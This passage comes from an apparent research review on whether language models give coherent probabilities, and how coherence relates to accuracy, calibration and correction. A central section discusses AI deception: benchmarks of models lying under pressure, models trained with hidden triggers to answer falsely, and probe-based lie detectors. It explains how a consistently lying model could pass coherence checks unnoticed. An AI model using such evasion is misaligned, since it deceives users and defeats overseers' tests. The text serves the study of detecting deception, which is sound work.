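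GLM 5.3 had noise of 0.53, which alone would leave a typical gap of 0.31 after averaging three wordings. The actual gap was about 0.33, so hardly any of it was persistent. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, noise alone would leave a gap of 0.29, but the actual gap was about 0.40.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Average error of direct answer | Rank correlation of gap and error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
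|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

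All gaps and errors are in log-odds. An asterisk marks a persistent part that Potash could statistically distinguish from zero. DeepSeek's persistent part exceeds its average gap because squaring gives more weight to a few large conflicts. Its median gap was 0.013, so it was almost exactly coherent on most questions and badly incoherent on a few.

The models with smaller average gaps tend to have smaller errors. The rank correlation between these two columns is about 0.79, though it is based on only seven models. The correlations within each model, which are more useful to a user, range from 0.40 to 0.62, and all are clearly above zero. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

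Expected evidence, the rule Potash tested, was one of the worst guides to accuracy when Paleka and colleagues used the trader's measure to compare forecasters. This is compatible with Potash's result. A check can identify the questions where a model errs and still rank models incorrectly, because some models make errors that the check can't detect.

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps, even when Potash held difficulty constant by comparing the three wordings of the same question. Each model's correlation between reasoning length and gap size lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero. These results cover only natural variation in length, so reasoning may still improve coherence.

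### How much of the link is arithmetic

Part of the correlation between gap and error would exist for any model. Two estimates of the same quantity that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Write x for the log-odds of the direct answer, d for those of the computed answer and t for those of the true probability. Then

|x − d| ≤ |x − t| + |d − t|.

The gap cannot exceed the sum of the two errors, so a gap of 1 means at least one error is 0.5 or more. Potash calls the gap a lower bound on the combined error.

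A simple model gives a rough estimate of the correlation this produces. Suppose the errors in x and d are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, and that every question is equally hard. The gap then contains no information about the question except what the inequality forces, yet the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the direct answer's error is about 0.37. Potash's figures of 0.40 to 0.62 are higher, but not by much, possibly because hard questions make both estimates less accurate. A model's two errors are probably not independent, so 0.37 is only a rough guide to how much of the correlation the inequality explains.

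Incoherence is still a useful warning of error, even though part of the correlation between them is arithmetical. A user without an answer key doesn't know the errors but can learn something about them from the gap, whatever causes the correlation. The arithmetical part does weaken any claim that incoherence is a symptom of some deeper confusion in the model.

### Which of two conflicting answers to trust

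The inequality doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and Potash found no general rule for telling which one is. This table covers the questions with a gap above 0.5, for the five models that had more than a handful of such questions.

| Model | Questions | Error of direct answer | Error of computed answer | Computed answer closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
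| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

The computed answer is probably the better choice with Gemini and the direct one with Haiku, although both figures come from few questions. Over all questions, coherent or not, the computed answer was closer to the truth between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. Breaking a problem into parts can help, but each part adds its own error. DeepSeek's errors, for example, were mainly in its probabilities for the hidden states. Joy found a similar split with label hierarchies, where going through the broad categories made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate.

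Sometimes the numbers themselves reveal the mistake. In one question, a laboratory had recorded 300 batteries from two production lines, and technicians had chosen slow charging more often for batteries from the older line. Potash asked how likely a random battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is 132/196, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had in fact charged slowly. But those batteries came mostly from the older line, where slow charging worked better. DeepSeek's own answers about the parts were all correct and gave

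0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging in the same question. In both cases, the conflict exposed a specific reasoning error, and the parts showed how to fix it.

### What coherence adds to calibration

A forecaster that always gives the base rate can be calibrated without being informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that, for rare events, it can even be better calibrated than one that tries to forecast each event. A coherence test does not reliably detect such a forecaster. It fails the test if it answers 0.05 to every question and also to every negation, but passes if it answers 0.95 to the negations.

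Matta and colleagues tested whether confidence estimates can also be calibrated but incoherent, or the reverse, in practice. They had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen answer each question 16 times, and measured its confidence in three ways. They asked it for the probability that its answer was correct, read the token probabilities of "True" and "False" when it checked the answer, and calculated the share of the 16 replies that agreed.

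In a test on short factual questions, the model's confidence in all the different answers to the same question should have totaled at most one, since only one answer can be right. On average, the total differed from one by 5.055 with written confidence and by 4.132 with token probabilities. Gaps this large arise when the model is highly confident in several conflicting answers. If it names six different years for the same treaty and rates each as almost certain, the total is nearly 6, which is nearly 5 too high. The model rated each answer right after giving it, without seeing the other 15 replies. Confidence measured as the share of replies that agree can't fail this check, because the shares always sum to one.

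Calibration also revealed the overconfidence, with a typical gap of 0.778 between confidence and accuracy for written ratings. But a tester can find the fault from the sum without knowing any correct answer.

The same near-certain scores made the model look coherent on other checks. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the second step alone, in which the question names the director. They argue that confidence should never fall when the question gets easier. Measured by the share of agreeing replies, confidence fell on 31.0% of questions. Measured by the near-certain scores, it fell on 4.9%, since two scores close to 1 can hardly conflict. The share of agreeing replies was still the better measure of confidence, despite having the most violations. It had a calibration error of 0.251 and separated right answers from wrong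 ones far more reliably.

The figure of 31% probably overstates the incoherence, partly because a coherent forecaster can break this rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the director is Rossi and has learned that Rossi was born in Rome, but the real director is Bianchi, whose birthplace it hasn't learned. It answers "Rome" to the full question with 90% confidence. When asked where Bianchi was born, it can only guess. Its confidence is lower on this easier question because it was wrong about the director, which doesn't violate any rule of probability. The rule holds only if the model would give the same answer to both questions.

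The other reason is noise. Suppose a model gives its main answer with a probability of 0.9 on both questions. In 16 replies to each, that answer's share will still come out higher on the full question about 38% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue against noise as the explanation because violations grew when they used more replies, but those violations were differences between paraphrases of a question, not failures of this rule.

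They also examined changes that improve calibration, to see whether coherence improves too:

- A version of Llama 70B with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its violation of the product rule for two-step questions was 15% larger.
- Using 16 replies instead of 4 lowered the calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339, while the differences between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508.
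- Telling a small Llama model to think step by step lowered the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. Differences between paraphrases barely changed (0.498 to 0.488), but the violation of the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

Violations remained in every case, so better calibration does not guarantee coherence. The abstract's claim that these changes leave structural violations "unchanged" is too strong, because step-by-step reasoning reduced one kind of violation by two-fifths. The product rule has the same weakness as the rule about easier questions, since it assumes that the model has the right answer to the first step. Each comparison used at most 200 questions per task.

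### Using a coherence score

The best-supported use of incoherence is to pick out answers for a second look. In Potash's study, the 25 questions on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap above 0.5 made up 19% of its questions but about 44% of its total error. A person with time to check only a fifth of the answers could usefully start with these. The same threshold would have been almost useless for GPT-6.1 Sol, which exceeded it on only two of 130 questions, accounting for about 3% of its total error. The method therefore works best on models that are often incoherent, and a tester needs a lower threshold for the others.

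A coherence score can also help a tester choose between models when the outcomes are years away. The results of Paleka and colleagues favour using conditional questions for this rather than simple negations. The tester should first confirm that the chosen check tracks accuracy on past questions of the same kind, and should look at how the probabilities are distributed. A model can pass seven of the ten checks if most of its probabilities are near 0.5, and others if most are near 1, even if its probabilities are uninformative.

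Even a good check can't detect errors that related answers share. On questions where the gap was at most 0.1, Potash found average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for a true probability near one half. The direct answer and the parts must share most of that error. If a model takes "usually" to mean 60% when the records were generated with 80%, its answers can all agree and still be wrong.

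## What incoherence shows about deception

To deceive is to state what one doesn't believe, intending that someone accept it as true, which is close to the definition of lying in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A wrong probability therefore doesn't show deception. If a model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.7 and the bank almost never cuts, the model may be lying or mistaken. To tell which, a tester has to measure what the model believes as well as what it states.

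Belief is hard to measure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The training may have changed the model's belief, or it may have taught it to produce the sentence by reflex. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

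### From incoherent numbers to a lie

A coherence test records only stated probabilities, so an argument from incoherence to deception needs further premises:

1. The model has coherent beliefs about the answers.
2. Its stated probabilities are incoherent.
3. So it has stated at least one probability that it doesn't believe.
4. It did so in order to mislead.
5. So it was deceptive.

If a model's beliefs are coherent and its stated probabilities are not, then at least some of the stated probabilities must differ from its beliefs. The test shows that the stated probabilities are incoherent, but it provides no evidence that the beliefs are coherent or that the model meant to mislead.

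A model can give coherent answers and still be dishonest. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a rise, a hold and a cut, but answers so as to make users expect a cut. It could swap "rise" and "cut" in every question before answering, which would keep its answers coherent. It could also understate the chance of a rise only when asked about it directly, but that answer would then be inconsistent with its honest answers to other questions.

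| | Belief | Exchanges rise and cut | Understates only a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A hold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A cut | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A hold or a cut | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A rise or a cut | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A rise or a hold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sure loss, first three events | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sure loss, all six events | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected Brier score, first three events | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

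The model that swaps two outcomes lies about four of the six events, yet its answers are perfectly coherent. Asking the questions in separate sessions doesn't expose it, because it can apply the same rule each time without access to its other answers. Any fixed false forecast works equally well, provided the model answers every question as if that forecast were true.

The model that lies about one event has a sure loss of 0.2, or 0.3 once the tester also asks about the combinations. Yet if its beliefs match the true frequencies, its forecast is the more accurate of the two false ones (last row). Sure loss therefore doesn't measure how far a model's statements are from its beliefs. Making the forecast coherent doesn't recover the beliefs either. The coherent forecast nearest to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which still puts the probability of a rise at less than half of what the model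 believes.

An honest model can give the same probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. It might assess each outcome separately, find little evidence for any of them and never compare the three. Qwen3.8-27B made a similar error in a test that gave it no reason to deceive. Its first-token probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to only 0.71.

A high sure loss is weak evidence of deception, even if deceptive answers produce one more often, because honest answers can also be incoherent. Suppose a model is deceptive in 5% of cases, and its sure loss exceeds some threshold in 60% of deceptive answer sets but only 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 30 deceptive sets and 190 honest ones exceed the threshold, so only about 14% of the sets above it are deceptive.

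### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Whether a model has coherent beliefs to misstate depends on what counts as a belief. One approach treats a belief as the probability that best explains the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this approach to check whether the probabilities a model states could be the ones guiding its choices. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked in one session for the probability of a condition, and asked in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

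If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about a patient, the model's decision should add no information about the true diagnosis. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients have the disease more often than the rest, the decisions contain information missing from the stated probability. The researchers also checked that decisions move consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. They prove that data passing both checks could have come from a roughly rational decision maker that believes the stated probabilities, whatever its preferences.

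They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities did not, though only a little for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Decisions moved in a consistent direction in all but one combination.

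A model's decisions can carry more information than its reported probabilities without any deception. If it writes 0.3 for every estimate between 0.25 and 0.35, its decisions can still reflect the finer estimate. Passing the checks doesn't prove honesty either, and Yamin and colleagues say that they can't rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model believes that a patient has the condition with probability b, always reports 1 − b, and bases its decisions on b. It would pass, because b can be calculated from the report, so the decisions add no information, and they still shift steadily as the report rises. They shift in the wrong direction for a doctor, but the checks allow any preferences, including a preference for treating healthy patients. A tester would have to assume that the model wants correct diagnoses to catch this lie.

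Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence directly. They compared the probability a model gave for a condition with the weighted average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact about the patient. Most models were much less consistent than a statistical baseline, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably the most coherent. A model can therefore act on the probabilities it states even when they are incoherent. Such a model is a counterexample to the argument's first premise, because it sincerely states incoherent beliefs.

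More recent models seem to have steadier beliefs about single events. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote out a suspected player in the party game Werewolf. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. One written probability had over 90% of the predictive power, relative to chance, of all the other answers combined.

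These results support using a model's written probability as a measure of its belief when it has no reason to mislead. They don't show that the model is honest, since a model that told the same lie in all 16 answers would be just as predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also found a reason why sincere answers can conflict. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A coherence test that uses separate sessions can therefore find incoherence among sincere answers. For example, if a model concludes in one session that a rise has a 0.7 chance and in another that a cut has a 0.5 chance, the probabilities sum to more than 1 even though the model reported both conclusions accurately.

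### Why a proper score doesn't guarantee honesty

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster that wants only to minimize the expected penalty. With any other goal, the best report can be a lie. Suppose a model believes that a rise, a hold and a cut have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It receives the Brier penalty, but also gains 0.4 points per unit of probability it reports for a rise, perhaps because it is selling something that a rise makes more valuable. For a belief b and a report x, it minimizes

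(x − b)² − 0.4x,

leaving out a constant. The minimum is at x = b + 0.2, so the model reports 0.7 for a rise. A heavier penalty shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it.

Whether a coherence test detects this lie depends on the model's other incentives. If the model has no stake in the other outcomes, it reports 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2 and have a sure loss of 0.067. If it also loses 0.4 points per unit of probability reported for a cut, it reports 0.7, 0.3 and 0. These sum to 1, so the forecast is coherent even though the model is now lying about two outcomes instead of one.

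Economists who use proper scores to elicit people's beliefs can usually assume that people want more money. Yamin and colleagues argue that we can't safely assume anything comparable about a language model, and that it is hard to offer a model a credible reward in a simulation. They also announced a proper score in the prompt. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question again did, but changed Llama-4 Scout's answers much more. The lack of an effect in the first two models is ambiguous, because neither an honest model nor one that ignores the announcement would change its answers.

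### Reading inconsistency as deception

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, infer deception from conflicting answers to linked questions. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom, using invented names, and states that contact passes along a chain. In some puzzles a link is missing, so the first person can't reach the last. The researchers ask the model whether the first person can reach the last, then ask in the same conversation about a stretch half as long that includes the gap. The long connection requires the short one, so answering "yes" to the long question and "no" to the short one breaks monotonicity. Wu and colleagues count this conflict as deceptive behaviour. They treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief because psychologists have found that people answer simple questions more truthfully.

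A second score is meant to capture intention. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's accuracy on complete chains and its accuracy on broken chains of the same length. The researchers reason that a model trying only to be correct should do equally well on both. A positive score indicates a tendency to invent connections, and a negative score indicates a tendency to deny them. The researchers also ask reversed questions, such as whether the first person *cannot* reach the last, to cancel any preference for the word "yes".

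Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. For most models, both scores moved further from zero as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. With ten people, the behaviour score was 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.28 for GPT-4o and zero for the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. They conclude that most models show deceptive tendencies even when nothing in the prompt encourages deception.

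They concede that neither score alone is enough to show deception. A model that guesses on hard questions can have a high behaviour score, and a model with a consistent false belief can have a high intention score. But they argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

However, a limited and honest model can score high on both. Suppose a model answers that two people are connected unless it detects a gap, and it detects 30% of gaps in long chains and 80% in short ones. It answers every complete chain correctly but only 30% of the long broken ones, so its intention score is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. If its two attempts are independent, it misses the gap in the long chain and then finds it in the short one 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time. Both scores rise as chains get longer and gaps become harder to detect, which is the pattern Wu and colleagues report.

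Two of the researchers' own results favour this explanation. o4-mini, a reasoning model that presumably finds the puzzles easy, had negligible scores at every length. They also gave GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B a reason to deceive by telling them that the user had a strong intuition that a connection existed. The intention score moved towards inventing connections, but the behaviour score barely changed. If conflicts between answers measured deception, an incentive to deceive should have produced more of them.

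### Requiring a consistent belief first

The MASK benchmark treats inconsistency in the opposite way. Ren and colleagues call an answer a lie only if they have evidence that it contradicts a stable belief of the model. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers given without pressure conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count a lie, whatever the model stated under pressure.

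MASK therefore does not classify incoherent models as deceptive. This avoids mistaking confusion for deception, but it can also miss a model that lies erratically on neutral questions.

The published scores are for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Of the ten that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 27% of items, and Grok 2 most, on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The researchers chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than verifying intent in each case.

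Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, come closer to using stated probabilities. They had models answer questions from MASK and two other tests, and rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. Another model, which wasn't shown these ratings, read the reasoning and the answer and labelled the answer deceptive or not. When the prompt didn't ask for falsehoods, Qwen3-32B rated a deceptive answer as less likely to be true than a non-deceptive one in 86% to 88% of random pairs. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 72% and 83%.

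These ratings show conflicts between what a model asserts and the probability it gives that assertion. The figures make them look like a clearer test for deception than they are, because the labelling model had the correct answers and would rarely label a true answer deceptive. Some of the difference may therefore come from models recognizing their errors.

The ratings also failed on some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a question contained a harmless trigger, such as a female name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen gave these false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. Either the training had changed what the models believed, in which case they weren't lying, or it had taught them to give false ratings as well.

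### A different meaning of coherence

A preliminary experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found that a coherence measure could pick out deceptive answers, but "coherence" has a different sense there. Answers to several questions are coherent if each makes the others easier to predict. The measure is the logarithm of the answers' joint probability minus the sum of the logarithms of their separate probabilities.

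In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers, and the same 30% dip their fries in it. The joint probability is 0.3, but the product of the separate probabilities is only 0.09, so the measure is log₂(0.3/0.09), or 1.7 bits. Also, 35% put mustard on burgers, 35% dip fries in ketchup and 17.5% do both, so the measure for that pair is only 0.5 bits. All these probabilities come from one distribution, so they satisfy every rule of de Finetti's. The paper's kind of coherence is about how well the answers predict one another, which is a separate matter from whether their probabilities fit together in de Finetti's sense.

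In the experiment, GPT-5 answered groups of about five related mathematics problems, either honestly or under instructions to write incorrect but convincing solutions. A far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, tended to rank the deceptive solutions higher when it scored each one alone by how probable its text was. It ranked the honest ones higher when the score measured how well the solutions in a group predicted one another.

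Qiu and colleagues show the difference in a plot but give no detection rate. The deceptive solutions were also wrong by design, and the experiment did not compare them with honest mistakes, so the measure could be detecting wrong mathematics regardless of intent. Correct solutions to related problems share methods, so any set of errors might predict one another poorly.

### Contrast-consistent search

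If a model's statements may be false, a tester can look for its beliefs in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposes a method for this, contrast-consistent search, which looks for an internal signal that satisfies complementarity.

The tester collects pairs of statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and records the model's activations for each. A probe, which is a small program that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, then learns from these pairs without being told which statements are true. For a pair with outputs q and r, training minimizes

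(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)².

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, show that the first term is a measure of incoherence. Any coherent pair has the form p and 1 − p. If distance is twice the squared difference, the distance from the outputs to such a pair is

2(p − q)² + 2(1 − p − r)².

This is smallest when p = (q + 1 − r)/2. Both numbers then change by (1 − q − r)/2, and substituting gives

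4 × ((1 − q − r)/2)² = (q + r − 1)².

The sure loss on a pair is |q + r − 1|/2, so this term is four times the square of the sure loss. For example, outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 have a sure loss of 0.1 and add 0.04 to the total.

The second term is necessary because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would be perfectly coherent but useless. But it also prevents the outputs from being degrees of belief. The penalty is 0.16 for a pair of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is. Even a successful probe can therefore show only whether the model represents a statement as true or false.

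Burns and colleagues often found accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. Two philosophers tried the method on LLaMA 30b in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Their probes achieved a low training loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the worst possible score. Some had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained a negation. Such a probe outputs 1 for one sentence and 0 for the other, which satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly. The philosophers had rescaled the activations to hide the negation, as Burns and colleagues did, but these probes still detected it.

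Their main objection is that many features besides truth obey complementarity. For any property, the probabilities that a statement has it and that it lacks it must sum to one. A probe could therefore track "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", and training would not correct it.

Adding more coherence rules helps only partly. Hess and Levine suggest training probes on larger sets of related events, so that the outputs must also satisfy rules such as additivity. A partition with three answers would rule out a probe that only detects negation. "The bank raises its rate", "the bank holds its rate" and "the bank cuts its rate" contain no negation, so such a probe would give all three the same extreme value, and the values would sum to about 0 or 3 instead of 1. But no set of coherence rules can rule out a probe that tracks what is true in a consistent false story, because exactly one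 answer is true in that story too. The probe therefore has the same weakness as the test of stated probabilities, since a coherent liar's forecast is a consistent false story.

A probe that disagrees with a model's output doesn't prove that the model is lying either. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues examined such disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using probes trained on labelled answers. In most disagreements, the probe or the model had low confidence. Confident disagreements in which the probe was right were common on only one of three datasets, where the probes also made many errors.

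### The missing comparison

None of the works cited here compares the sure loss of honest and deceptive answers over a partition. Such a study would need models whose beliefs the researchers had established by other means. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that come close. One writes in its private reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

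Existing lie detectors did poorly on the 13 trained models. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had typical accuracies of 81% to 85% on models that researchers had merely prompted to lie, but their accuracies fell to between 50% and 65% on the trained models, where 50% is chance. A judge that read the private reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity, because researchers must already be able to detect a lie to prove that a test model is lying.

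A partition with known chances would make it easier to establish what the model believes. The prompt could describe an urn with 70 red balls, 20 white and 10 blue, and the tester could confirm from the model's bets that it uses those proportions. The model would then answer questions about all six events in separate sessions, sometimes with a reason to make red seem unlikely. Because irrelevant remarks alone raised GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss by up to ten times, the study would also need sessions with an equally long remark that gives no reason to lie. If the sure loss rose only when the model had a motive to lie, that would suggest it lied about some events but not others. If the sure loss didn't rise, the tester could still compare the answers with the urn to tell whether the model had been honest or had lied consistently.

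## Repairing incoherence and training against it

A developer can correct incoherent probabilities after a model gives them, or train the model to give different ones. Correction doesn't change the model and keeps the original probabilities available, but the developer has to repeat it for every question. After training, the model no longer gives the original probabilities.

Replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one is sure to improve the total score, and asking about all the events together often removes most of the incoherence. Both methods require a list of the possible answers, which an open question, such as what year an actor was born, doesn't provide.

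### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have the model answer a question, generate its own rival answers, and rate its confidence in each one separately. Suppose it gives 0.6 to "born in 1980" and 0.6 to each of four other years. These sum to 3, and dividing by that total lowers the confidence in 1980 to 0.2.

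Wang and Stengel-Eskin explain such large totals by suggestibility. A model that knows little about a topic tends to rely on its prompt, so asking about a claim raises its confidence in that claim. They assume that this inflates the confidence in every answer to a question by the same factor. If the underlying confidences sum to one, the stated ones sum to that factor, and dividing each stated confidence by the sum recovers the underlying one.

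The model's rival answers may repeat one another or be compatible with its original answer, so the full formula gives each rival two weights:

corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × v(c)).

Here f is the stated confidence, c₀ is the model's answer, and the sum runs over the rivals c. The weight u(c) shrinks when other rivals mean the same thing, so two spellings of one name count roughly as one answer. The weight v(c) is the estimated probability that c contradicts c₀. Both weights come from a separate model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The maximum leaves the confidence unchanged when the total is below one, because the list may not include the true answer.

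To check the explanation, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total of the ten ratings had a higher mean and median on questions the model answered wrongly. But some wrongly answered questions had totals near zero, as if the model had detected that it lacked the answer, and many correctly answered ones had totals above one.

The complete method averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled replies that give the same answer. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than the best rival method's by 0.077 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, by 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA and by 0.055 on claims in generated biographies. With 10 model calls per question, it did better than measuring agreement among 100 sampled replies.

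Dividing each probability by the total can't change which answer to a question ranks highest. It helps by separating questions on which the model gives one answer a high probability from questions on which it gives five answers equally high probabilities. It doesn't correct a firm misconception, because when a model gives 0.95 to a wrong answer and almost nothing to the rivals, the total is already near one. Division also assumes that all the probabilities are inflated by the same factor, which can be false. If a model gives 0.9 to the right answer, but gives 0.3 to each of four rivals only because the prompt mentions them, division lowers the right answer to 0.43.

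Even a correction that is sure to improve the Brier score can turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) moved a small Qwen model's probabilities to a nearest coherent set, without training. For statements paired with their negations, the share on the correct side of 0.5 rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. For statements asked in two wordings, the share fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Suppose a true statement gets 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in the other. Averaging gives 0.45 for both, which lowers the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605 but puts both answers on the wrong side of 0.5.

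A corrected probability can also become a training target. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, compare a model's stated confidence with its true-or-false self-check, normalised over rival answers. When the two differ enough, they adjust the model slightly. If the model states 0.9 and the normalised check gives 0.3, the new target is 0.825, because they cap the correction at 0.15 and then halve it. An untouched copy of the model supplies the check, so errors in the adjusted model can't feed back into its targets.

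Across four small models, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 56% to 78% without using any correct answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, the gap fell from 0.170 to 0.050, below the normalised check's 0.065. Some of the gain may come from lowering confidence everywhere. With the published formula and the setting for that model, a check against four rivals can't give a confidence above 0.51, however sure the model is. The method also adjusts only the model's confidence in its own answer, so it doesn't directly teach the model to give compatible probabilities to the rivals.

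### The sure loss as a penalty

Andrews proposes training directly against the sure loss. A developer generates events with known logical relations, asks the model for their probabilities, solves the linear program and adds the result to the model's existing training loss. The developer doesn't need to know which events occur, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited. A second model could search for sets of events on which the first has a large sure loss.

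The best bet also shows which way to move each number. If the bettor's stake on an event is b, a small increase in that event's probability changes the sure loss by −b times the increase. Take the model that gave 0.5 to a rise, 0.3 to a hold, 0.2 to a cut and 0.6 to "a hold or a cut". In the best bet, the bettor sells half a unit each of "a rise" and "a hold or a cut", so training would at first lower only those two numbers. As they fall, a different bet becomes the most profitable, and training then adjusts other numbers.

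Andrews's case for penalising sure loss depends on both directions of the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem. Coherent probabilities have no sure loss, so a model that has one is incoherent, which justifies the penalty. The converse shows that removing the loss is enough, because when the sure loss is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers and no further check of the same answers can find an incoherence. A penalty on selected rules, such as complementarity alone, doesn't guarantee this.

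The theorem doesn't determine which distribution the model ends up with. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a rise, a hold and a cut have zero penalty, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals. The guarantee also holds only for the wording used, so Andrews suggests describing each event in several ways and also penalising differences between the probabilities the model gives to those descriptions.

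Dragonevskiy explains why ordinary training on text might never remove such disagreements. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of formal texts but only 30% of casual ones come from those who assert it. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. Both probabilities correctly describe the authors, but together they have a sure loss of 0.2, and training on more text of the same kind won't change that loss.

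The style of a text in the training data is evidence about who wrote it, so one could argue that the two answers need not agree. But a user wants to know about the claim, and the user's formal writing is not evidence about that.

### Early training experiments

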